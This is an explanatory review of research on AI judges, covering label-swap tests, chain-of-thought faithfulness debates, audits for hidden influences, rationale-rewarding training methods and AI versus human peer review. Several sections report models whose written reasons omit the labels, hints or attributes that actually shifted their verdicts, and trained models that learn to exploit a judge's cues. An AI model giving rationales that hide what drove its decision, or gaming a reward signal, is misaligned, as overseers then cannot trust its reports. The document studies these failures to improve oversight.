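The paper calls violating the first condition "outcome anchoring" and violating the second "rationale anchoring". A judge can satisfy both conditions and still give an unfaithful explanation, for example if it always rewards length but always writes about accuracy. The paper therefore treats cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

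In the experiments, judges compared pairs of summaries under five conditions. In the first four, the judge saw no labels, correct labels (one summary by a language model, the other by older extraction software), reversed labels, or an uninformative placebo badge. In the fifth, it first judged under reversed labels, then learned the correct ones and could revise its verdict. In most experiments, a single language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

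When the judges gave a verdict directly, they revised it in 76% to 85% of cases after learning the correct labels. They still did so in 76% to 82% of cases when they first had to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The paper's remedy, proof before preference, reduced revisions to between 5% and 22% of cases. In this procedure, described earlier, the judge must take notes with quoted passages before giving any verdict, then score from the locked notes alone.

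Proof before preference also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. With this method, 15% to 26% of the judges' explanations echoed that cue, for example by presenting the extra length as detail. The share was 30% to 55% for direct judges and 48% to 70% for judges that reasoned through the criteria.

It is less clear how much of this would carry over to ordinary judging. With labels hidden, judges using the method called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie. That was mostly right for this material, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences for a label to change, and near-identical summaries can't show whether it would still pick the better text when there is one. The judge also sees the labels while it takes notes, so the labels could slant the notes. Removing the labels before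 judging would be simpler where possible, though an answer's length or style can't be removed in the same way.

The evidence that labels drove the direct verdicts is also weaker than the paper suggests. Gemma 2 9B preferred the first summary 540 times out of 1,000 without labels and all 1,000 times with correct labels. If it was following the labels, reversing them should have moved it to the second summary, but it still preferred the first 800 times. Mistral 7B preferred the first summary 1,000 times under both labellings, so its net shift by the label-swap measure would be zero. Perhaps the presence of any label pushed these models towards the first summary, or perhaps the paper's tables mix up the conditions. The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which verdict the reversed labels favoured.

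The figures on how much the rationales changed are also doubtful. Where the verdict stayed the same, the paper reports an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations written with and without labels, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Unrelated texts would normally score about 0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well below that. The experiments suggest that the evidence lock is a promising way to make verdicts more stable, but they don't establish that it makes rationales faithful.

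### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Much of the debate about unmentioned influences comes from work on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the usual test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. In that test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint added, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. On three small models, the test counted the reasoning as unfaithful in roughly 80% or more of the switches.

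A model's answer results from a huge number of small computations happening together, so a few sentences can't list everything that influenced it. Leaving one influence out doesn't make the stated reasoning false. Someone may recommend a restaurant for its fish without mentioning that a friend suggested the place, and the fish can still be a real reason for the recommendation.

They back this up with three kinds of evidence. First, they took the cases that the hint test had counted as unfaithful and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. When the hint was a pattern of black squares marking the suggested answer, Qwen3 32B changed its answer in 47 of 65 cases on one set of questions. But the result depended heavily on the hint. When the prompt's metadata contained the answer, removing the reasoning changed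 only 1 of 471 answers by Llama 3.3 70B on the same questions. In another test, which trains the model to forget single steps of its reasoning, many of the supposedly unfaithful explanations also contained steps that affected the answer.

Second, they had each model answer many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers mentioned the hint. With 16 answers and the professor hint, that chance reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from brevity. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k for almost any model. If a model mentioned the hint at random in one answer out of ten, the chance over 16 answers would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for every type of hint, whereas the squares and metadata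 hints gained little from extra answers in the small models. The small gain could also mean that these models hardly ever mention those hints, which by the authors' own reasoning looks more like real unfaithfulness.

Their third argument is the strongest. They separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from the effect that passes through the written reasoning. Write x for the question and x_h for the question with the hint, c and c_h for the reasoning that the model writes in each case, and p for the probability it gives to the hinted answer:

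direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In an invented example, the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the reasoning it prompted, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.25. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero with the professor hint for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The reasoning therefore partly determined the answer, rather than only justifying one that was already settled.

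This is good evidence that the written reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that a reader would learn from it why the model answered as it did. In one of their examples, the model with the hint treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. That argument may well have helped produce the wrong answer, but a reader would take it for an ordinary mistake and not suspect the hint.

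The experiments also concern multiple-choice questions rather than judging, and the model that checked for mentions found only 31% of those that people found. The main results still held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only the cases with no hint-related words. For AI judges, the order of writing matters more. The prompt in both label-swap studies asks for the choice first and the reason second, so the label can't have influenced the verdict through the written reason. The argument from brevity still applies, since the same prompt asks for a brief explanation.

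### What the label tests still establish

Even if Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove unfaithfulness, comparing the verdicts still shows that GPT-4o's choices depended on the date label. This comparison requires no theory of explanation. Someone who read GPT-4o's rationales would not have found out about the label's influence, and Zaman and Srivastava themselves accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence.

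These results do not support the stronger claim that the judge first settled on a verdict because of the label and then invented reasons for it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) likewise treats an unmentioned change of answer in its own experiments as established, but answer-first reasoning as an inference. There is also no evidence that the judges were hiding anything. Many verdicts stayed the same when the labels were swapped, and the quality of the answers may well have decided those. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that tests with planted hints cover only part of the question of whether a model's reasoning is faithful, and that different measures can give conflicting results on the same data.

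An incomplete explanation can still do harm. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* looked at denied requests and found that 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason would still have left the applicant facing a second refusal. A rule system made those decisions, so they aren't evidence about judges' own verdicts, but an author who revises an essay based on a partial rationale could have the same problem.

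Training can also widen the gap. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic problems learned to follow a hint that was usually right. It followed wrong hints more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them. The paper classifies this as incompleteness, but anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed the change.

### Auditing a judge by its rationales

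Before the label tests, most studies of judges' explanations didn't test whether the explanations reported what drove the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed work that presented written rationales as a way to make judges more transparent. Some of these studies didn't evaluate the explanations at all, and others checked whether they were coherent or stable from one run to the next. None examined faithfulness. The checks tested what measurement theory calls face validity, meaning that the results look plausible. This is a weak test because language models are unusually good at producing plausible text, even when they are wrong, and a convincing rationale can persuade a reader whether or not it is faithful.

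Rationales are still useful to an auditor, who can check them for false claims about the work and investigate any judge that cites an author's education as a reason. But the auditor can't rule out that a judge relied on some factor just because its rationales never mention it, and reading more of them won't help much. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date in its 200 rationales for the dated stories, yet its net shift was 71 points.

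An auditor who suspects a particular factor can test for it with the label swap, counting mentions only where the verdict changed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors nobody has thought of. One language model proposes attributes that might affect decisions, and the software creates two versions of each case, one with the attribute and one without. It then looks for attributes that shift decisions by a statistically significant amount but that the model being tested cites in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions, which are close to judging but not the same task.

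The hidden effects in hiring were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, much smaller than the label effects in the story comparisons. An attribute that was a hidden influence in one model often did not count as hidden in another, because the second model's explanations mentioned it.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the two applications differed by a single sentence about religion. The model's explanation for rejecting one was the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but it approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so an auditor would notice the problem only by comparing them.

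## Why do detailed explanations go wrong, and can judges be improved?

Developers often train an AI judge by reinforcement learning. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict for many pairs of answers, and when the verdict matches the human label, training makes both the rationale and the verdict more likely. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judge that counts the characters in an advertisement and one that praises its emojis get the same reward for picking the right answer.

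### Training on verdicts alone

Lai and colleagues trained two small judges this way, starting from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. The 14B model's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%. Its spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts with the wrong main reason, rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Over 1,000 comparisons, that means 14 more correct verdicts, but the number that are correct for the right reason falls from 445 to 401. On the other two benchmarks, its spurious correctness rose by about nine points.

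The 8B model's spurious correctness barely changed, falling by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and rising by 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other two. So verdict-only training doesn't always make the reasons worse, but it didn't make them much better in either model.

Wang and colleagues found a similar decline with their own measure. Their base model recovered 25.1% of the experts' reasons before training and 21.1% after training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, which the training did not include, the figure fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. This judge and one that was also rewarded for its reasons were almost equally accurate throughout training, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

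Verdict-only training also changed the kinds of reasons the judges gave. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the faults in each judge's reasons. Praising one answer without comparing it to the other increased far more than any other fault, from 17.8% of the reasons before training to 62.0% after. Judges made more vague claims too, such as "the code has a logical error" with no mention of where.

Wang and colleagues think that the judge drops careful checks because they hardly affect its reward. This is plausible because counting characters or tracing a program takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, and only some comparisons depend on the result. Length, formatting and confident wording are visible in every pair and often accompany the better answer. A model with no special training as a judge can also skip careful checks, as o3-mini did when it relied on a heading for the character limit.

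### Noticing a fault without marking it down

A judge can find the right fault and still give the wrong score. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models grade 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real mathematics exams. For each of the 14 problems, the judge got a reference solution and a rubric that gave points for particular steps. It analysed the student's work first and then gave a total. These are the results, in per cent of answers:

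| Grader | Same score as the expert | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 48.7 |
| Second human grader (50 answers) | 82.0 | 0 |

The second human grader used the same rubric, so its wording can't have been hopelessly ambiguous.

In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and called it a "Major Error", but then gave credit for the later steps, which the student had carried out on the wrong function. It awarded 11 points out of 14, while the expert gave 2. In another answer, the student had to show that a sequence was geometric but checked only the first few terms, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini identified both mistakes and gave 10 out of 14, while the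 expert gave 5.

Both rationales correctly describe the student's mistake. They would probably pass a check of whether the judge found the main fault, and the student could learn something from them. But a student who saw 11 out of 14 would think the mistake hardly mattered.

Gemini's leniency in the first case is understandable. Many teachers give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier slip, and Gemini may have applied that custom where these graders didn't. Mao and colleagues classified the 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, Gemini and the experts differed on how many points to deduct for an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit that the experts withheld. In 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation. In one of these, the student gave the correct area of a triangle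 without showing how the side lengths followed. Gemini gave full marks on the grounds that mentioning the law of cosines implied the missing algebra, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

The same judges did better on 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models. Gemini was off by two points or more on 12.8% of those, compared with 28.7% of the students' answers, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make less predictable mistakes than models do, and the students' faulty steps were harder for a small language model to predict. Some of the gap might come from the software that converted the students' handwriting into text, although the researchers checked its output against the scans and removed doubtful cases. Either way, a developer who tests a judge only on model-written answers may overestimate how well it will grade students.

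In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment. The official committee failed all three models on this part, and the AI judges' assessments often diverged from the committee's. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the AI judges were lenient, and the models are now old. The mathematics results are better evidence and come from newer models, though not the best ones of late 2026.

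### Instructions, rubrics and tools

The simplest remedy, telling the judge to be more careful, didn't work in the mathematics test. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini to verify the student's steps before scoring, the share of answers on which it was off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. When several copies of the judge voted, the share was 31.2%. These increases amount to about 14 and 6 answers, so the changes may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Gemini and Qwen also stayed below 40% exact agreement when they were shown two graded answers to the same problem.

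Giving the judges a rubric written for the particular problem wasn't enough either. It might work better if the judge only decided whether each required step was present and a program added up the points, as in the true-or-false set-up of Zhang and colleagues. The judge would then no longer decide how many points to deduct for an error, but it could still credit steps that the student never wrote, as Gemini did in the triangle problem.

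Tools should help most where the judge skips a mechanical check. A short program can count the characters in a slogan exactly, and running code on test cases is more reliable than reading it. But a judge may rely too much on the tool's output, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the incomplete amendment record in Shah and colleagues' citation test.

### Asking a narrower question

Some of the trouble comes from what people ask the judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets are above the $100,000 limit and they also own a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation for the refusal mentions only the assets. A judge asked whether that reason is correct should say yes, but the family could bring their assets under the limit and be refused again because they own a home.

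Three AI judges rated 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. The study used AUROC to measure how well each rating separated explanations that could lead to approval from those that couldn't. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would changing the facts it names get the request approved? |
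|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The second question probably works better because the judge has to apply the rules again with the changed facts, instead of approving each statement in turn. Asking it also seems to improve the answers that follow. GPT-6 Luna's rating of overall quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when it came right after the question about approval and 0.89 when the judge rated quality alone.

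The improvement depends on the judge, as Qwen3.8-27B's result shows. The researchers could tell which judges to trust because a program could work out the right answer from the rules, which isn't possible for an essay. A teacher could still ask a judge whether fixing everything on its list would earn the essay a better mark, and occasionally test the answer by having someone make the changes and a human regrade the essay.

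A related change helps the model that writes the explanation. When *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* added a sentence asking for every rule that caused the denial, all 14 open models with room to improve gave explanations that could lead to approval more often, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The explanations also became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts irrelevant to the decision. When a denial had at least four independent reasons, the small models' explanations still failed more than half the time.

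### Why wrong reasons matter for training

Relying on a cue such as formatting may not matter much when a judge only ranks existing answers, as long as the cue usually goes with quality. It matters much more when the judge's verdicts are used to train another model, because that model can learn to produce the cue.

Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of answers, only one answer has a bulleted list, and it is the better answer in 75 of the pairs. A judge that always picks the answer with the list will be right 75% of the time. Another judge reads the content and is also right 75% of the time, because some of the pairs are hard. Both judges get the same benchmark score, but they have different effects when used to train a model. A model trained with the first judge can raise its reward by putting a list in every answer, whether or not the content improves. The second judge also makes mistakes,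 but if they don't follow a simple pattern, the model has to improve the content to raise its reward.

Something like this probably happened with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two judges that Lai and colleagues compared. They were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gave the wrong main reason much more often, and only the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The judges also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove that the bad reasons caused the collapse. A cleaner test is to train the same judge with and without a reward for its reasons.

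### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues did this by multiplying two rewards:

reward = rationale reward × verdict reward

The verdict reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so a judge that reaches the wrong verdict gets no reward even if its reasons are excellent. A judge that reaches the correct verdict gets little reward if its reasons don't match the experts' checklist. The rationale reward also depends on the order of the reasons. For each of the judge's reasons that matches the checklist, the program calculates the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons.

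Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first and third match. The rationale reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth match instead, the reward is only (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or about 0.16. The judge therefore earns the most reward by putting the important reasons first.

With this reward, the judge recovered 37.2% of the experts' reasons, compared with 25.1% before training and 21.1% after verdict-only training. The gain on creative writing was small, from 23.9% to 25.3%, so most of the improvement may be specific to the kind of comparison used in training. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons.

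Both parts of the reward were necessary. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge's verdicts no longer matched its reasoning.

Lai and colleagues use a stricter rule in their method, R-Align. The judge gets 1 if its verdict is correct and its rationale gives the reference reason, and 0 in every other case. They then used each version of their judges to train the same small model, whose average score on eight benchmarks was 53.9 before this training:

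| Judge | Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, % | Average score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only training | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| 14B, original | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only training | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 29.2 | 61.7 |

The judge with R-Align training produced the best model at both sizes. The gains over verdict-only training are about two points, but they aren't uniform. The model trained with the 8B R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Spurious correctness also doesn't fully predict the outcome, since verdict-only training raised it in the 14B judge without making that judge worse for training models.

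Rewarding a judge's reasons can also make its verdicts more accurate, which makes it harder to tell whether better reasons help on their own. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the larger judge with the combined reward got 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, while the verdict-only judge got 75.7%. The model trained with the combined-reward judge also did better on creative writing, scoring 69.1 compared with 62.0, but this could be due to the judge's better verdicts rather than its better reasons. The 8B judges in the table are more informative because the verdict-only and R-Align versions were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the R-Align version still trained the better model. I find this encouraging but not conclusive, since it comes from one pair of small judges.

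### Who supplies the reference reasons?

Both methods need a reference to compare the judge's reasons with, and good references are scarce. Wang and colleagues used the experts' written comments in HelpSteer3, but most datasets of human preferences record only which answer people chose. The researchers doubt that a language model can supply the missing reasons, because even the best models recovered only about 40% of those the experts gave.

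Lai and colleagues used a language model, Gemini-3-Pro, to write the reference reasons for the training data, as they did for the tests. This allows training on far more data, but a reason the model writes after learning the verdict may be a plausible justification rather than the reason people had. Part of the fall in spurious correctness from 46.9% to 29.2% could therefore come from the judge learning to explain its verdicts the way Gemini does. The trained models' benchmark scores are better evidence, since most of those benchmarks don't depend on Gemini's explanations.

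A judge can also lose its reward when it gives a good reason that the reference leaves out. This could discourage a capable judge from pointing out what the annotators missed.

### Decision certificates

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, try to do without reference reasons. They treat the rationale as a certificate for the verdict and check whether it justifies that verdict. The judge compares the two answers on criteria such as correctness and clarity, states what it observed in each answer, names a winner for each criterion and then gives its verdict. Other language models help score the result in three ways.

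Soundness measures whether the observations are true and whether the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on. For coverage, GPT-4o-mini reads the two answers without seeing the rationale, then lists and weights up to six issues that should decide the comparison. The coverage score is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with well-supported claims.

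Decision support measures whether the comparisons in the rationale are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion k has a weight ω_k, and the weights add up to 1. The comparison on that criterion lies between −1 (B is clearly better) and 1 (A is clearly better). If the rationale establishes only that it lies between L_k and U_k, the score assumes the value in that range that is worst for the verdict. For a verdict in favour of A:

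decision support = (1 + Σ ω_k · L_k) / 2

For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Any criterion the rationale doesn't mention counts against the verdict. Suppose the verdict is A, and the rationale shows that A is better on the first two criteria but doesn't mention the others. Counting those as wins for B gives a score of (1 + 0.60 − 0.40)/2 = 0.60. If the rationale had covered only correctness, the score would be (1 + 0.30 − 0.70)/2 = 0.30, whereas treating the unmentioned criteria as ties would have given 0.65.

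The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A gives the correct figure of about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. Two rationales support A. The first identifies the conversion error and scores 0.944 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and decision support, or 0.981 overall. The second describes the five-minute result as factually correct and supports A mainly for its presentation. It scores 0.232 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage, but still scores 1 for decision support because its stated comparisons favour A. Its overall score is 0.488.

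A reward based only on the verdict would be the same for these two rationales. Sun and colleagues instead use them as a training pair, with the first as the one to imitate. In about 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs, both verdicts are correct but the rationales differ in quality. They tested the judge on the experts' checklists from HelpSteer3, with a score for matching reasons that is again higher when those reasons come early. The score was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without these pairs and 0.262 after training with them. The method never used the experts' comments, so this is fairly independent evidence that the reasons improved.

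Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important fault appeared or disappeared, and checked whether the judge's assessment of that point changed. The Llama-based judge updated its assessment in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after, and the Qwen-based judge in 87.2% before and 93.4% after. A rationale is more useful to an overseer if it changes with the evidence. But the test measures what the judge wrote about the edited point, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish what drove the verdict.

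The certificate scores also have weaknesses. When the researchers deliberately damaged good rationales, the overall score dropped noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with a key issue removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of the rationales to which they added only true but irrelevant details.

Omissions are hard to catch because the coverage score depends on GPT-4o-mini's list of issues. On 500 examples with human annotations, its lists included only 29% of the issues people had identified, and the larger GPT-4o did no better than 30%. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage and still leave out most of the issues a human annotator would have raised. The training also needs human labels for the verdicts, and Sun and colleagues tested it only on judges with 8 billion parameters.

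## How does AI feedback compare with expert feedback, point by point?

Before a scientific journal publishes a paper, it usually asks two or three other scientists to review it. They write criticisms for the editor and the authors, often several pages long. Peer review is a good place to compare AI feedback with expert feedback because AI and human reviewers both write at length about the same paper, and a specialist can check each criticism. An AI reviewer is an AI judge whose main output is its rationale, and some give no verdict at all.

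A judge gets no credit under rationale consistency or spurious correctness for finding real faults that the reference leaves out. In peer review, researchers have instead asked scientists to rate each criticism on its merits, whoever wrote it.

### Rating 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and each paper's authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so AI models could review the same version the human reviewers had seen. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as agents that could open the supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. They were instructed to support each criticism with quotations.

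Then 45 scientists from matching subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They first decided whether a criticism was correct, meaning that the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. If it was correct, they rated its significance as 0 (better left out), 1 (marginal, such as a typo) or 2 (fixing it would meaningfully improve the paper). If it got at least a 1, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, has a significance of 2 and comes with enough evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human review overall. These are the averages over the papers:

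| Reviewer | Correct, % | Significance, 0 to 2 | Enough evidence, % | Fully positive, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3 | 1.39 | 92.2 | 48.2 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1 | 1.30 | 89.7 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 1.61 | 97.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 1.53 | 96.5 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 1.56 | 89.5 | 50.2 |

GPT-5.2's share of fully positive criticisms was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the best human reviewer of each paper (95% confidence interval: 3 to 20). The other two models were also slightly ahead, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

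All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the human's. GPT-5.2 did better overall mainly because its correct criticisms were more often about something important.

Significance is also the rating on which the scientists agreed least. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, the two gave the same level only 60% of the time (κ = 0.31). They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were correct. Averages over hundreds of criticisms can still be reliable despite this disagreement, but the rating of a single criticism is less so. The scientists apparently knew which reviews came from AI models, which could have biased them for or against those reviews.

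### Five criticisms against nine

The prompt limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8, and one made 72. The limit seems more likely to raise the AI reviewers' share of fully positive criticisms than to lower it, though Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. A human reviewer who lists five serious problems and five typos scores 50%, but would score 100% if a limit of five made them drop the typos.

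In total, however, the top-rated human reviews contained 544 fully positive criticisms, compared with 259 in GPT-5.2's reviews and 244 in the lowest-rated human reviews, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. That is about five per paper for the top-rated human and between two and three for GPT-5.2. An author would therefore have learned about twice as much from the best human review, but would also have had to read the typos.

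This may be why the scientists were less impressed by each AI review as a whole. They judged GPT-5.2's review to match or beat the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, even though it had a larger share of fully positive criticisms. The figure was 32.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3% for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The AI reviewers might have kept up their quality if they had been free to write more. When Kim and colleagues later raised the limit from 5 to 15 criticisms, GPT-5.4 wrote 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and the share rated fully positive didn't fall, though an AI model did the rating. A cleaner comparison would ask human reviewers for their five main criticisms too.

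### New criticisms and repeated ones

Two criticisms count as the same if they find the same fault in the same part of the paper. If one reviewer objects that Figure 2 has no error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, both criticisms are about the same figure, but they count as different. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the criticisms because there were over 65,000 pairs. It was right on 92.7% of 164 pairs that people had labelled, and the researchers corrected the totals for its error rates.

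About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, close to the 84% for criticisms that a human had also made. The unmatched criticisms were slightly less likely to be rated fully positive (48% compared with 55%). Roughly one AI criticism in eight was therefore both new and rated fully positive.

Studies that treat the human review as the answer key can count correct AI comments as errors. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) matched AI comments on 20 computer-architecture papers with the human reviews and scored them by hits, misses and false alarms. If the Nature-family results carry over, most of the comments counted as false alarms are correct.

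Human reviewers also missed most of each other's criticisms. Only 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms appeared in another's review of the same paper, compared with about 27% for a single AI reviewer. This supports the earlier suspicion that a careful person would also score well below 100% on rationale consistency, though there is much less to say about two short answers than about a research paper.

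The AI reviewers repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did. Across two AI reviews of the same paper, 21% of the possible pairs of criticisms matched, compared with 3% across two human reviews. The gap is partly due to the AI reviews being shorter. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, so a 3% match means they share two or three of their nine points. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form only 16 pairs, so a 21% match means they share about three of their four points. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as much as people do, rather than seven times. Even so, there is little reason to ask a second model if it will repeat three of the first model's four points.

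Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the places in the papers that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. A journal that replaced three human reviewers with these three models would lose more than half of those criticisms. It would lose far fewer by replacing only one reviewer, because an AI reviewer overlaps with a human slightly more than two humans do with each other.

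### Field norms and missed passages

The scientists could also write comments on the reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 recurring types. Five of them account for almost three quarters of the comments:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Treats accepted practice in the field as a fault | 54 |
| Too harsh, or asks for work outside the paper's scope | 46 |
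| Claims that something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeats another AI reviewer | 28 |
| Vague or wordy, with no clear request | 24 |

One of the papers came from LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. One criticism from GPT-5.2 was that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis because the paper left out some of the settings. The scientist who rated it agreed that the settings were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such details internal and physicists don't expect authors to publish them.

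Claude Opus 4.5 criticized another paper, which projected air pollution in China, for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The paper did describe a calibration procedure for that bias, including an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to memory. When an agent has read more text than the model can hold at once, it continues from a summary, and details get lost.

These two mistakes cause different problems. Pointing to the equation could answer Claude's criticism of the pollution paper. The criticism of the LHCb paper is accurate as far as it goes, so an editor from another field might well insist on a change that no specialist would ask for.

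The paper describes the 16 weaknesses as ones human reviewers don't share, but its tally includes only comments about AI reviewers, so it can't show how often human reviewers have the same weaknesses. The lowest-rated human reviewers were wrong at least as often as any of the models.

The scientists also left 132 comments about the strengths of the AI reviews. The most common strength was checking statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by reading the authors' code (28). In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the algorithm and the code, and found that a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. The scientist who rated this comment was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long.

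### When an AI model rates the criticisms

Nobody wants to spend another 469 hours each time a new model comes out. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, in which an AI model rates AI reviews of 78 papers using the same three questions. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that the grader finds fully positive. Recall is the share of the good human criticisms that the AI reviewer also made, where "good" means that both scientists who rated the criticism found it fully positive. F1 combines the two:

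F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best F1, 50.9%, just ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 with 50.5%. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision, 93.8%, but a recall of only 26.6%, so its F1 was 41.4%. These scores are for the reviews the models wrote and don't measure how well a model grades.

The F1 of about 50% is low partly because the reviewer could make only five criticisms, too few to cover a long list. With the limit at 15, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its F1 to 58.6%. There is no human score for comparison, but a person might not do much better on recall, since one human recovered only about a quarter of another's criticisms in the main study.

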